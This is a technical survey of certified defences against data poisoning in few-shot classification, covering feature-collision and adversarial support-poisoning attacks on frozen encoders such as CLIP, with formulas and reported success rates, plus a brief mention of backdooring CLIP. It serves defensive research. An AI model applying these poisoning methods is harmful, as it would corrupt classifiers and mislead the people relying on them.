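# Robust statistics as certified defences against data poisoning in few-shot learning

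## Few-shot classification and the poisoning of support samples

Few-shot classification is the task of sorting inputs into classes using only a handful of labelled examples of each class. A biologist with five photographs of each of five bird species might want a program that names the species in a new photograph. Because there are so few examples, someone who tampers with a single photograph can sometimes change the program's answer. Researchers call this kind of tampering data poisoning. One defence uses robust statistics, which studies estimates that a few bad values cannot change much, such as the median. Wang, Zou and Jia (2024), in *FCert*, used estimates of this kind to prove that certain few-shot predictions stay the same whatever an attacker does to a limited number of examples. They describe this as the first such proof for few-shot classification.

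### The encoder and the task

A neural network trained from scratch on twenty-five photographs would memorise them and learn little else. Few-shot methods avoid this by using an encoder, a model already trained on a large amount of other data. The encoder turns each input into a feature vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and inputs with similar content tend to get nearby vectors. OpenAI trained the encoder CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs, and Meta trained DINOv2 on 142 million images. Users normally leave the encoder's parameters unchanged and work only with the vectors.

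The labelled examples for the new task are called support samples, which together form the support set. The unlabelled input that the user wants to classify is called the query. A task with $C$ classes and $K$ support samples per class is called $C$-way $K$-shot, so the bird example is 5-way 5-shot and has 25 support samples.

The simplest classifier for this setting comes from Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*. Write $g$ for the encoder and $x_i^c$ for the $i$-th support sample of class $c$. Each class gets a prototype, the mean of its support feature vectors:

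$$p_c = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} g(x_i^c)$$

The query $x$ then gets the label of the nearest prototype:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_{c}\; \lVert g(x) - p_c \rVert$$

Once the encoder exists, the classifier needs no further training. Snell and colleagues trained their own encoder for this classifier on thousands of small practice tasks, each with a support set and queries. On a standard image benchmark, the classifier got 49.4% of queries right in 5-way 1-shot tasks and 68.2% in 5-way 5-shot tasks. They chose the mean to represent each class because it is the point with the smallest total squared distance to the support vectors. Because the distances are squared, a vector that lies far from the rest can shift the mean a lot.

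With Euclidean distance, the boundary between any two classes is the plane halfway between their prototypes, at right angles to the line that joins them. Snell and colleagues point out that the classifier is therefore linear, and its weights are computed directly from the prototypes.

Linear probing is the other standard method. The user computes the same feature vectors and trains a linear classifier on them, with a weight vector $w_c$ and an offset $b_c$ for each class. The classifier predicts the class with the largest score $w_c^\top g(x) + b_c$. An optimiser fits the weights to the support labels, so the influence of one support sample is harder to write down than it is for a mean.

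### Poisoning the support set

In an evasion attack, the attacker adds a small perturbation to a query so that a sound classifier mislabels it. This affects only that query. A poisoning attack instead changes support samples before the user builds the classifier. The resulting classifier can mislabel queries that nobody has altered, and the same poisoned support set can affect every later query.

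Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, sort poisoning attacks by what the attacker alters. Some attackers only flip labels. Others only perturb the inputs, which is called a "clean-label" attack because the labels still look correct, as when an altered picture of a cat still looks like a cat and is still labelled "cat". An attacker with more access can change both. One attacker may want to reduce accuracy overall, while another may want to cause a particular mistake on a particular input with no other visible damage.

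How realistic this threat is depends on where the support samples come from. Wang and colleagues consider a user who downloads a few images per class from the internet, and they concede that an attacker may be unable to poison the samples when they are few and come from a trustworthy source. The reviewers who accepted their paper also raised the concern that the threat model might not be pervasive or realistic in broad settings. That concern is fair for a laboratory that photographs its own specimens, but weaker for someone who takes the first five search results.

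Inspecting the pictures by hand seems to be a poor safeguard, even when there are only twenty-five of them. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite an inspection study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisons that changed the image but left the label correct.

### Feature collision

The best-known clean-label attack is feature collision, from Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. The attacker picks a target $t$, the input that should get the wrong label, and a base image $b$ from the class that the target should land in. The attacker then looks for an image that resembles the base to a human eye and has nearly the same feature vector as the target:

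$$x' = \arg\min_{x}\; \lVert g(x) - g(t) \rVert^2 + \beta\, \lVert x - b \rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the feature vector towards the target, the second keeps the pixels near the base image, and the weight $\beta$ sets the balance between them. The search starts at the base image and alternates between a gradient step that brings the features closer to the target and a step that moves the pixels back towards the base image. An honest annotator labels the result with the base class because it looks like a member of that class. A classifier that fits this label has to assign the base class to a point right next to the target in feature space, so it tends to assign the base class to the target as well.

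Shafahi and colleagues tested this attack on a classifier that distinguished dogs from fish using a frozen InceptionV3 encoder and a trained linear layer. They added one poisoned image to a training set of 900 images per class and repeated the experiment for 1,099 targets. Every attack succeeded, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong label. Accuracy on the other test images fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%, so a user monitoring overall accuracy would not have noticed the attack.

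They also explain why 100% should not be expected in general. Their linear layer had 2,048 trainable weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit every example exactly, including the poison. This caveat offers little reassurance for few-shot learning, because a linear probe on 25 support samples also has far more weights than examples and, unless heavily regularised, can fit whatever the support set contains.

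When they let the whole network train, a single poison no longer worked, because the early layers adjusted until the poison's feature vector moved back among those of its own class. They then needed about 50 poisons and a faint overlay of the target image to reach success rates of up to 60%. Freezing the encoder makes few-shot learning possible on so little data, but it also prevents this adjustment and so removes an obstacle for the attacker.

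For the prototype classifier one can follow the effect with a pencil. If an attacker moves one of the $K$ feature vectors of a class by $\delta$, the prototype moves by $\delta/K$:

$$p_c' = p_c + \frac{\delta}{K}$$

In a simple example, two classes have five support samples each, and positions are measured along the line that joins their prototypes. The cat prototype is at 0 and the dog prototype is at 10, so the boundary is at 5. A query at 5.5 is labelled "dog" because it is 4.5 from the dog prototype and 5.5 from the cat prototype. An attacker then shifts one cat vector from 0 to 5.5, the query's position, as a perfect feature collision would. This moves the cat prototype by 5.5/5 = 1.1, so its distance to the query drops to 4.4 and the label changes to "cat".

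The same attack fails for a query at 7. A collision there moves the cat prototype only to 1.4, which is 5.6 from the query, while the dog prototype is 3 away. Colliding one of the five support vectors with the query therefore flips the label only for queries near the boundary. The attacker can still flip the label for the query at 7 by moving the altered vector to 30 instead, which puts the cat prototype at 6, one unit from the query. The formula for the mean puts no cap on $\delta$, but in practice the encoder limits it, because the attacker must find an actual input whose feature vector lies that far out. Some users also rescale all vectors to length one, which keeps any shift below a fixed size.

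### Adversarial support poisoning

Feature collision targets one query, whereas the attack in *Attacking Few-Shot Classifiers with Adversarial Support Poisoning* (Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner, 2021) is meant to make the classifier fail on all queries. The attacker jointly perturbs several support samples, under a cap on the change to any pixel, to maximise the classifier's loss on a set of queries the attacker holds, called the seed queries. This involves computing gradients through the whole procedure that turns a support set into a classifier. Oldewage and colleagues reported that the attack could make predictions worse than chance.

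*Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*, a follow-up by Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022), gives fuller measurements. They attacked Simple CNAPs, a few-shot classifier with a prototype-style final step and a small ResNet-18 encoder. The attacker could alter 20% of the support samples in every class and change each pixel by about 5% of its range. They compared this with a "swap" attack that needs less computation, in which the attacker makes ordinary evasion examples one at a time and inserts them into the support set. The table gives accuracy in per cent on queries that were not used to craft the attack.

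| Dataset | No attack | Joint attack | Swap attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 52.2 | 14.8 | 42.8 |
| Aircraft | 78.5 | 7.2 | 65.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.6 | 13.5 | 51.8 |
| Quick Draw | 74.1 | 41.3 | 57.7 |
| MNIST | 90.3 | 68.9 | 85.8 |

The joint attack was even more severe on the seed queries, where it reduced accuracy on the aircraft images to zero. Simple CNAPs differs from the frozen-encoder setting because its encoder adjusts to each support set, so the poison can act through that adjustment as well as through the prototypes. But Oldewage and colleagues say they saw similar outcomes with plain prototype classifiers.

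All of this assumes that the attacker knows the victim's model. When Oldewage and colleagues crafted the poison on one encoder and used it against another, most of the effect disappeared. In one test on CIFAR-100, with half of the support set poisoned and a larger pixel budget, accuracy on the attacker's copy fell from 54.5% to 3.6%. On a second ResNet-18, trained on the same data under similar conditions, it fell only from 40.1% to 28.9%, and the crude swap attack did about as well. None of the remedies they tried made the joint attack clearly better than the swap attack, and they concluded that poor transfer is an obstacle to using it in practice. Feature collision has the same weakness. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes it as reliable against a model the attacker knows, and crafts poisons against several encoders at once for use against an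 unknown one.

This is probably not very reassuring for users of a public encoder. Anyone can download CLIP or DINOv2 and compute gradients through them, so an attacker who correctly guesses which encoder the victim uses is in the favourable case. Shafahi and colleagues made the same argument in 2018 about the encoders that were popular then.

The InceptionV3 and ResNet-18 figures are now dated. Wang and colleagues attacked prototype classifiers and linear probes built on two newer encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, and dropped the requirement that poisoned samples look innocent. They replaced support samples in the wrong classes with feature collisions. In the query's own class, they substituted samples whose feature vectors lay far from the query's when attacking prototype classifiers, and images of another class under the original label when attacking linear probes. Both classifiers tolerated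 only a few poisoned samples. Their accuracy under this attack was lower than the accuracy Wang and colleagues could prove for their own method under any attack of the same size.

Feature collision has since been used against related targets. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) applies it to the frozen CLIP or BLIP encoders inside reward models, which score images while developers tune an image generator. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) reports success rates near 100% with 0.1% to 1% of the training data poisoned, but this is a backdoor attack and does not concern few-shot support sets. Han and colleagues still include feature collision among the seven attacks they use to test their 2026 defence.

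### Why researchers wanted proofs

The first defences were empirical, meaning that researchers tested them against known attacks. Oldewage and colleagues proposed a form of adversarial training, in which the model is trained on poisoned examples, and reported much better robustness. *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers* (2021) proposed another early defence and noted that little had been written about poisoned support sets.

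A defence of this sort can work very well against the attacks it was built for. Han and colleagues train a detector that compares each training image with a small set that experts have verified as clean or poisoned. On CIFAR-10 it found at least 480 of 500 poisons in every test with feature collision and two related attacks, a strong result but one limited to those attacks. They also describe Deep k-NN, a filter that discards a sample when its label disagrees with the labels of its neighbours in feature space. It does well against clean-label poisons but has no advantage once the attacker manipulates labels too. Other defences rely on a reference set that the user presumes to be clean, and a study that Han and colleagues cite found that five of these failed when less than 1% of the reference set was poisoned. For one of the five, a single poisoned image among a hundred made it perform worse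 than a random baseline.

A more serious problem is the adaptive attacker, who studies the defence and designs an attack to evade it. Wang and colleagues, and Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025) in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, both give this as their reason for abandoning empirical defences. Accuracy under any one attack is only an upper bound on accuracy under the worst attack, and the gap between them is unknown. A defence that has withstood ten attacks may fail against the eleventh, and after it is patched, attackers can look for a way around the new version.

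A certified defence comes with a proof, based on the classifier's arithmetic, that the label of a given query cannot change as long as the attacker stays within a stated limit, such as altering any two support samples in any way. The proof covers every attack within that limit, however clever. Not every classifier permits such a proof. The plain prototype classifier does not, at least against an attacker who can place a feature vector anywhere, because moving one vector out of five can shift the mean to any point the attacker chooses.

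## What a certificate against poisoning promises

A certificate is the proof that a certified defence gives for one query. Its budget $T$ is the largest number of altered support samples it allows for. The certificate's value depends on what counts as an alteration and on whether $T$ is large enough for the attacker the user faces.

### The attacker and the two budgets

Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows every clean support sample, the classification algorithm with its settings, and all the encoder's parameters. The attacker may also pick one query and use the whole budget on it. These assumptions are generous, given that Oldewage and colleagues' attack lost most of its effect when they crafted the poison on the wrong encoder. The guarantee also covers attackers who know less, because they must choose from the same possible alterations. However, certified figures may understate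 how well the classifier would do against ordinary attackers.

The attacker can change both the input and the label of a chosen sample in any way, but each class must still have $K$ samples afterwards. Wang and colleagues justify this constraint by noting that the user selects the support samples and can select the same number for every class. The support set of the bird task is then like 25 labelled places, five for each species. The attacker picks some of the places and puts any image in each. A sparrow in a place labelled "finch" amounts to a flipped label, and a finch with faint noise added is a clean-label poison. A photograph of a car is also allowed. The attacker cannot relabel one sparrow as a finch without making another change, because that would leave four sparrows and six finches.

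Lai and colleagues use the same rules. The basic guarantee in both papers assumes that the encoder and the query are intact, and attacks on either must be treated separately.

The budget can take two forms. A total budget lets the attacker alter up to $T$ samples anywhere in the support set, which Wang and colleagues call a "Group Attack". A per-class budget lets the attacker alter up to $T$ samples in every class, which they call an "Individual Attack". With $T = 2$ in the bird task, the total budget allows 2 altered images out of 25 and the per-class budget allows 10. An attacker with a per-class budget of 2 can produce every support set that a total budget of 2 allows, so a certificate for the per-class budget also holds for the total budget at the same $T$. The converse fails, because an attacker with a total budget of 2 cannot alter two sparrows and two finches at once.

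*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) and *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) instead measure an attack by the number of samples inserted into or deleted from the training set. Altering a sample counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion. Levine and Feizi report that they can certify at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images against nine insertions or deletions, which covers only four altered images in the sense used here.

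### The certified poisoning size

Write $f(x; D)$ for the label that the classifier built on support set $D$ gives to query $x$. Let $d(D, D')$ be the number of places in which two support sets differ, and $d_c(D, D')$ the number of those places that belong to class $c$. The support sets within reach of an attacker who starts from $D$ are then

$$\mathcal{B}(D, T) = \{D' : d(D, D') \le T\}$$

for the total budget. For the per-class budget the condition becomes $d_c(D, D') \le T$ for every class $c$. The certified poisoning size of a query is the largest budget at which no reachable support set changes its label:

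$$T^*(x; D) = \max\{\,T : f(x; D') = f(x; D) \text{ for all } D' \in \mathcal{B}(D, T)\,\}$$

$T^*$ varies by query. A query deep inside its class may have $T^* = 2$, while one near a boundary may have $T^* = 0$, which guarantees nothing. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) points out that any classifier can offer this trivial guarantee, so the challenge is to prove larger values.

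Nobody can find $T^*$ by trying all the alternatives. In *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019) count the cases for a much weaker attacker, who can only have added samples. Checking whether a label depends on any two of 13 training examples means training 92 decision trees, one for each way of removing at most two. With 1,000 examples and up to ten removals, there are about $10^{23}$ cases. An attacker who can substitute any image has vastly more options, even with 25 samples. A certified method therefore works out the worst case from the classifier's arithmetic. The method of Wang and colleagues does this by sorting a few distances.

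For some methods, the certified size is only a lower bound on the $T^*$ defined above. Drews and colleagues, for example, say that their tool is always right when it declares a label robust, but that it misses some robust labels. Wang and colleagues prove that their certified size is exact apart from ties, meaning that some attack with one more altered sample either changes the label or produces a tie.

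Levine and Feizi contrast certificates for single inputs with older guarantees against poisoning, which ensure a certain average accuracy on new data if the new data and the clean training data come from the same distribution. A certificate for a single input does not need this assumption. The proof holds even if all five sparrow photographs were taken in one garden on one sunny afternoon.

### Using a certificate when the support set may already be poisoned

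Wang and colleagues define $T^*$ for a clean support set and compute it from clean benchmark images. A user who worries about poisoning has only a support set that someone may already have altered, so they cannot compute $T^*$ from the clean one.

A certificate computed on a poisoned set can still cover the clean set, because replacement works in both directions. Suppose an attacker has replaced images 3 and 17 in the bird task. Replacing those two images with the originals would restore the clean set, so the clean set is two alterations away from the poisoned one. If the user computes a certificate on the poisoned set and gets $T^* = 2$, the certificate covers every set within two alterations, including the clean one. The user does not need to know which images the attacker replaced.

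In symbols, let $D$ be the clean set, $\tilde D$ the set the user sees, and $a = d(D, \tilde D)$ the number of samples the attacker altered. Since $d(D, \tilde D) = d(\tilde D, D)$,

$$a \le T^*(x; \tilde D) \;\Rightarrow\; D \in \mathcal{B}\big(\tilde D,\, T^*(x; \tilde D)\big) \;\Rightarrow\; f(x; D) = f(x; \tilde D).$$

The same reasoning applies to each class separately when the budget is per class. A certificate computed on the observed set therefore proves that the clean set would have given the same label, as long as the attacker altered at most $T^*$ samples.

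Drews and colleagues build this point of view into their definition. They start from the user's training set and consider the neighbouring sets an adversary "could have attacked to yield" it. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) likewise states its guarantee for the possibly corrupted sample that the learner receives.

The argument needs care when the attacker can only add or only remove samples, cases that Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) distinguish from replacement in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*. If the attacker has only added samples, the clean set is the seen set with some samples removed, so a certificate on the seen set has to cover removals. Drews and colleagues give the example of a user who suspects that an attacker contributed ten training points but does not know which. The user checks that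 the label stays the same whichever ten points are left out.

Symmetry also does not make the two certified sizes equal. An attacker who alters $a$ samples, with $a \le T^*(x; D)$, cannot change the label but may bring the remaining samples closer to a tipping point. Any set within $T^*(x; D) - a$ alterations of the seen set is within $T^*(x; D)$ alterations of the clean one, and so

$$T^*(x; \tilde D) \ge T^*(x; D) - a.$$

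The certified size can therefore fall by as much as $a$. If a query has $T^* = 2$ on the clean set and an attacker alters two samples, the label is safe, but the user may compute $T^* = 0$ on the seen set and have no proof that the label is safe. A query needs $T^* \ge 2a$ on the clean set to guarantee a certified size of at least $a$ after $a$ alterations.

Published experiments on clean support sets show how many labels survive $T$ alterations. A user may be able to certify fewer labels from the altered set, and the clean-set results guarantee such certification only for queries with a certified size of at least $2T$. Balcan and colleagues account for this in their definitions by crediting their method at a given level only for inputs where it reports at least that level on every sample the attacker could have produced.

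### Consistency and correctness

A certificate proves that the clean set would have given the same label, but that label may still be wrong. For example, if the encoder gives two similar species nearly the same feature vectors, the classifier may label a chiffchaff as a willow warbler with or without poisoning, and that wrong label can be certified.

Balcan and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that ignores its training data and always answers "negative". It receives a certificate for every input at any budget, but it is right only on inputs whose true label is negative. Gao and colleagues explicitly allow certificates for wrong predictions. Their definition requires the claimed robustness to hold "regardless of y being a correct prediction or not". They explain that there is usually no way to be sure a learner's label is correct, so a guarantee restricted to correct labels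 would be hard to use.

Balcan and colleagues do guarantee correctness, but they need another assumption. The user has to name a family of classifiers and assume that one of them labels everything correctly. Their method then considers every classifier in the family that could be the correct one, because it makes no more errors on the seen data than the attacker's budget allows. If all of these classifiers agree on the query, their answer must be correct.

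This is hard to apply to few-shot learning. Suppose there are two classes with five support samples each, and the family consists of all linear classifiers on the feature vectors. With the query, that makes eleven vectors in a space of hundreds of dimensions. Unless the vectors are arranged in an unusual way, some linear classifier fits all ten support labels and puts the query in the first class, and another fits them and puts it in the second. The candidates disagree even when nobody has altered the samples, so the method can certify almost nothing. A user who wanted proof of correctness from ten samples would have to assume a far narrower family, which requires knowing a lot about the classes in advance.

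Certified accuracy is the share of test queries whose predicted labels are both correct and certified. Researchers measure it on queries whose true labels they know, and extending it to new queries requires a separate statistical argument.

A certificate promises consistency rather than correctness, so a wrong label can be certified when the attacker exceeds the budget. Suppose the attacker replaces four of the five sparrow images with finches, so that the classifier calls a finch a sparrow. The seen set may well give a positive certified size for the label "sparrow". In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) make the same point about certificates against perturbed queries. An input that an attacker has already perturbed can have a certificate too, so having one does not show that the input is clean. They worry that words such as "guaranteed" will lead users to drop other security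 measures, and argue that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a user can act on.

That last claim seems too strong for poisoning. It holds for a user who has no idea how many samples an attacker could have altered. But a user with good reason to believe that the number is at most two can conclude from a certified size of two that poisoning has not changed this label. Cullen and colleagues concede the equivalent point for perturbed queries when the user knows a limit on the attacker. The remaining disagreement is about how often users know such a limit.

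### Whether the threat is realistic

A certificate seems to add little security when a support set is small and comes from a trusted source. Users can look through 25 images in a minute, or take the photographs themselves. In the meta-review published with the paper by Wang and colleagues, the conference's reviewers doubted that poisoning is a widespread threat to few-shot learning, and Wang and colleagues make an exception for small sets from trusted sources.

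Users who collect their images from the internet, by contrast, may not spot an alteration by looking through them. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one poisoned support image makes the classifier label the query a cat, although the poisoned image looks the same as the clean version. Lai and colleagues note that people now use open software platforms to adapt pretrained models with small datasets from many sources, some of them untrustworthy.

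This defence of the threat model is reasonable, but it describes a weaker attacker than the one in the proofs. The attacker in the proofs can put a car among the sparrows, which a human inspector would notice. A user who both inspects the images and computes certificates is therefore better protected than the certified figures suggest, because inspection removes the crude alterations and the proof still covers the subtle ones. Lai and colleagues exploit this in a variant that limits how far each altered image may move from the original.

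In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about access to their data and models. They concluded that poisoning is possible in practice, but that researchers often assume an attacker who can alter an unrealistically large share of the training data. In their example, an outsider can access 1% of a company's data, which is too little for most published attacks.

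The share of poisoned samples is a poor guide to whether an attack is realistic when the support set is as small as it is in few-shot learning. A per-class budget of 2 with five samples per class is 40% of the support set, which looks absurd by that standard, but even one image out of 25 is 4%, so no attack on the bird task can stay below 1%. The attacker cares about how easily one or two images can get into the user's selection. That might be easy if the user takes the top search results for a rare species, which has few images, and hard if the user picks at random from thousands. The survey covers training data in general and does not show which case is more common.

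Certificates are also useful when there is no attacker. The definition of $\mathcal{B}(D, T)$ does not depend on why a sample is wrong, so a photograph the user mislabelled by accident counts as one alteration. If the certified size is at least 1, the predicted label would be the same with any other photograph in that place, including a correct one. Wang and colleagues mention a related benefit for support samples that are merely unusual for their class. For a laboratory that takes its own photographs, this may be a better reason to want a certificate than the threat of sabotage.

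### Justifying T

The classifier can compute $T^*$, but not how many samples an attacker has altered. A certified size of 2 therefore means that poisoning has not affected the label if at most two samples were altered. The user needs a reason from outside the data to believe that this condition holds.

A rough calculation shows how much the choice of budget matters. Suppose each of the 25 images in the bird task has the same small chance of being poisoned, independently of the others. The table gives the probability that the number of poisoned images exceeds a budget of 2.

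| Chance that a given image is poisoned | More than 2 among all 25 | More than 2 among the 5 of some class |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| 5% | 12.7% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 46.3% | 4.2% |

If each image has a 5% chance of being poisoned, a total budget of 2 is exceeded in about one support set in eight, and a per-class budget of 2 in fewer than one in a hundred. This is a good reason to prefer per-class certificates where they are available, although fewer queries will qualify for them.

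The calculation is too optimistic because real attackers do not poison images independently. Someone who wants to corrupt the results for one species will upload several images of that species, so counting sources is safer than counting images. If the five sparrow photographs come from five unrelated websites, a per-class budget of 2 means that the attacker controls at most two of those sites. But if three of the photographs come from the same account, one dishonest account holder can exceed the budget. The method of Wang and colleagues cannot certify more than two altered samples per class when there are five, so in that case the user would need photographs from other sources.

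## Breakdown and influence in very small samples

The limit of two altered samples out of five comes from robust statistics, not from any one method. The basic results of robust statistics are about single numbers rather than feature vectors, but they apply to few-shot classification because the distances from a query to the five sparrow images are five numbers, and so are the values of any one coordinate of the five sparrow vectors.

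### Contamination, influence and breakdown

Peter Huber laid much of the groundwork in 1964 with a model in which most of the data follow a roughly known distribution $F$, usually Gaussian, while a share $\varepsilon$ comes from an unknown distribution $H$:

$$(1-\varepsilon)F + \varepsilon H$$

Statisticians call this mixing-in of bad values "contamination". In Huber's model, the bad values occur by chance, as when an instrument occasionally fails. A poisoner is more dangerous because they can look at the samples first and choose which to replace. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, lists this adversarial contamination among the field's modern topics.

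There are two standard ways to measure how an estimate responds. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied what is essentially the first derivative of an estimate with respect to contamination. Write $\hat\theta(F)$ for the value an estimator gives on the distribution $F$, and $\Delta_x$ for a distribution with all its weight on the single value $x$. The influence of $x$ is then

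$$\mathrm{IF}(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{\hat\theta\big((1-\varepsilon)F + \varepsilon\Delta_x\big) - \hat\theta(F)}{\varepsilon}$$

The influence of a value $x$ on the mean equals $x$ minus the mean, so it grows without limit as $x$ moves further out. For the median of a standard Gaussian, the influence is $\sqrt{\pi/2} \approx 1.25$ for every $x$ above the centre and $-1.25$ for every $x$ below it, so a value of 1,000 has the same influence as a value of 1.

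The breakdown point measures how many values an attacker must replace to push the estimate arbitrarily far. Davies and Gather, in *The Breakdown Point*, trace the idea to Hampel's work of 1968 and 1971, and the simpler version for finite samples to Donoho in 1982 and to Donoho and Huber in 1983. *Breakdown and Groups* gives the finite version, which for a list $x$ of $K$ numbers is

$$\frac{1}{K}\min\Big\{k : \sup_{x'} \big|\hat\theta(x) - \hat\theta(x')\big| = \infty\Big\}$$

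where $x'$ ranges over all lists that differ from $x$ in at most $k$ places. This is the same freedom that a poisoning budget of $k$ gives an attacker.

Rousseeuw (2019), in *Robust Statistics*, uses an illustration from Galileo to distinguish influence from breakdown. Influence is like the effect of a small weight, which is proportional to its size, while breakdown occurs when the weight is large enough to break whatever is holding it up. The distinction matters for five samples because replacing one of them is 20% contamination, far from the limit $\varepsilon \to 0$.

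### Four estimators on five numbers

The numbers 8.8, 9.6, 9.9, 10.5 and 11.2 have a mean of 10.0 and a median of 9.9. The trimmed mean with trim count $m = 1$ drops 8.8 and 11.2 and averages the other three, which also gives 10.0.

Huber's estimator is a compromise between the mean and the median. The mean is the point $\mu$ at which the deviations $x_i - \mu$ add up to zero. Huber's estimator solves the same equation after cutting every deviation larger than a threshold $b$ back to $b$:

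$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\psi_b(x_i - \mu) = 0, \qquad \psi_b(r) = \max(-b, \min(r, b))$$

With $b = 1.345$, a common choice for data whose standard deviation is about 1, none of the five deviations is large enough to be clipped, so the estimate equals the mean.

Now an attacker replaces the smallest numbers with 100, which raises the estimates as much as values of that size can.

| Estimator | Clean | One replaced | Two replaced | Three replaced |
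|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.0 | 28.2 | 46.3 | 64.3 |
| Trimmed mean, $m = 1$ | 10.0 | 10.5 | 40.6 | 70.4 |
| Median | 9.9 | 10.5 | 11.2 | 100.0 |
| Huber, $b = 1.345$ | 10.0 | 10.6 | 11.5 | 99.1 |

If the attacker uses 1,000 instead of 100, the mean after one replacement rises from 28.2 to 208.2, while the other three entries in that column stay the same. An estimate that survives a replacement may still move, but only by an amount that the honest values determine.

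For a small, well-aimed change, the median of five numbers is five times as sensitive as the mean. If the attacker moves the middle number from 9.9 to 10.4, the median rises by 0.5 and the mean by 0.1. Even in large samples, an estimator's influence function does not determine its breakdown point. Rousseeuw points out that a trimmed mean and a suitably tuned Huber estimator can have the same influence function, although the trimmed mean breaks down at 25% contamination if it drops a quarter of the data from each end, and the Huber estimator only at 50%.

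Deleting outliers before averaging can fail because an outlier can inflate the standard deviation used to detect it. A textbook rule flags any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. Rousseeuw applies it to the logarithms of ten incomes, nine of them between 9.5 and 10.5 and one at 15.21. The rule misses the outlier, which inflates the standard deviation so much that it is only 2.8 standard deviations from the mean. When he instead measures its deviation from the median, in units of a spread based on the middle half of the data, the result is 31.

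The rule could not have worked on a list that short. The most extreme case is a single value at $L$ with the other $K - 1$ values at 0. The mean is then $L/K$ and the standard deviation is $L/\sqrt{K}$, so the outlier lies

$$\frac{L - L/K}{L/\sqrt{K}} = \frac{K-1}{\sqrt{K}}$$

standard deviations from the mean, however large $L$ is. This is 1.79 for five values and 2.85 for ten. With ten or fewer support samples per class, the three-standard-deviation rule can never flag anything.

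### How many replacements each estimator survives

One replaced value can move the mean arbitrarily far, but a trimmed mean that drops the $m$ largest and $m$ smallest values stays bounded under $m$ replacements. Suppose the attacker has replaced $m$ of the $K$ values, and take any value that remains after trimming. At least $m + 1$ values, including that one, are as large or larger, and at most $m$ of them are the attacker's, so at least one honest value is as large or larger. By the same reasoning, at least one honest value is as small or smaller. Every value in the average therefore lies within the range of the honest values. With $m + 1$ replacements, the attacker can set all of them to some huge value, and one will remain in the average after trimming.

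The trim count can be at most $\lfloor (K-1)/2 \rfloor$, since at least one value must remain to average. At that maximum, only the middle value remains, or the middle two if $K$ is even, so the trimmed mean is the median. The median therefore withstands $\lfloor (K-1)/2 \rfloor$ replacements, which is 2, 4 and 7 for $K = 5$, 10 and 15.

Huber's estimator tolerates the same number of altered values. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, proved a breakdown point of one half for a family of estimators that includes it. In the equation above, each altered value can pull with a force of at most $b$, and the unaltered values can pull back just as hard, so a minority of altered values cannot move the estimate arbitrarily far. With five samples, however, $b is hard to choose. Rousseeuw notes that such estimators do not adapt to the scale of the data, so the user must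 first estimate the spread robustly. The usual estimate is the median distance from the median, rescaled to match the standard deviation of a Gaussian. Park, Kim and Wang (2019), in *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators*, found by simulation that with five Gaussian values this estimate is about 18% too small on average. The median and the trimmed mean do not require an estimate of spread, which makes them easier to use on a handful of samples.

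For $K = 1$ or 2, replacing even one example can break the estimate. The median of one or two numbers is their mean, and *Robust estimation in very small samples* (2002) gives three values as the minimum for a robust estimate of the centre. These estimators therefore cannot protect one-shot classification from poisoning.

Published breakdown points follow different conventions. The definition above counts the smallest number of replacements that breaks an estimate, so the median of five values has a breakdown point of 3/5. Park and colleagues count the largest number the estimate survives, which gives 2/5. They prefer their version partly because the first definition gives the mean of two numbers a breakdown point of 1/2, which seems far too high.

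### The cost on clean data

Robust estimators ignore some of the information in clean data. Statisticians measure this loss by efficiency, here the variance of the mean divided by the variance of the robust estimator. For large samples from a standard Gaussian, an estimator's variance is proportional to its average squared influence. This average is 1 for the mean and $\pi/2$ for the median, because every value has an influence of $\pm\sqrt{\pi/2}$ on the median. The median's efficiency is therefore $2/\pi$, or about 64%.

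Park and colleagues simulated ten million Gaussian samples of each size up to 100 and found that the loss was slightly less in small samples.

| Samples per class $K$ | Replacements the median survives | Efficiency of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 1 | 74% |
| 4 | 1 | 84% |
| 5 | 2 | 70% |
| 10 | 4 | 72% |
| 15 | 7 | 66% |

A median of five values is about as precise as a mean of 3.5 values, which is an efficiency of about 70%. Estimators that tolerate fewer replaced values lose less precision. The trimmed mean of five values with $m = 1$ has an efficiency of about 88%, calculated from the standard variances and covariances of ordered Gaussian samples. The Hodges–Lehmann estimator is the median of the averages of all pairs of values. Park and colleagues put its efficiency at 93% to 94% for five values, depending on which pairs are included, and it also tolerates one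 replacement. With 15 values it tolerates four, compared with seven for the median.

These percentages probably overstate the harm to a classifier's accuracy. Feature coordinates need not be Gaussian, and a classifier only needs the right class to be closest, not a precise estimate of its centre. A prototype that is 20% noisier will often leave the ranking of classes unchanged.

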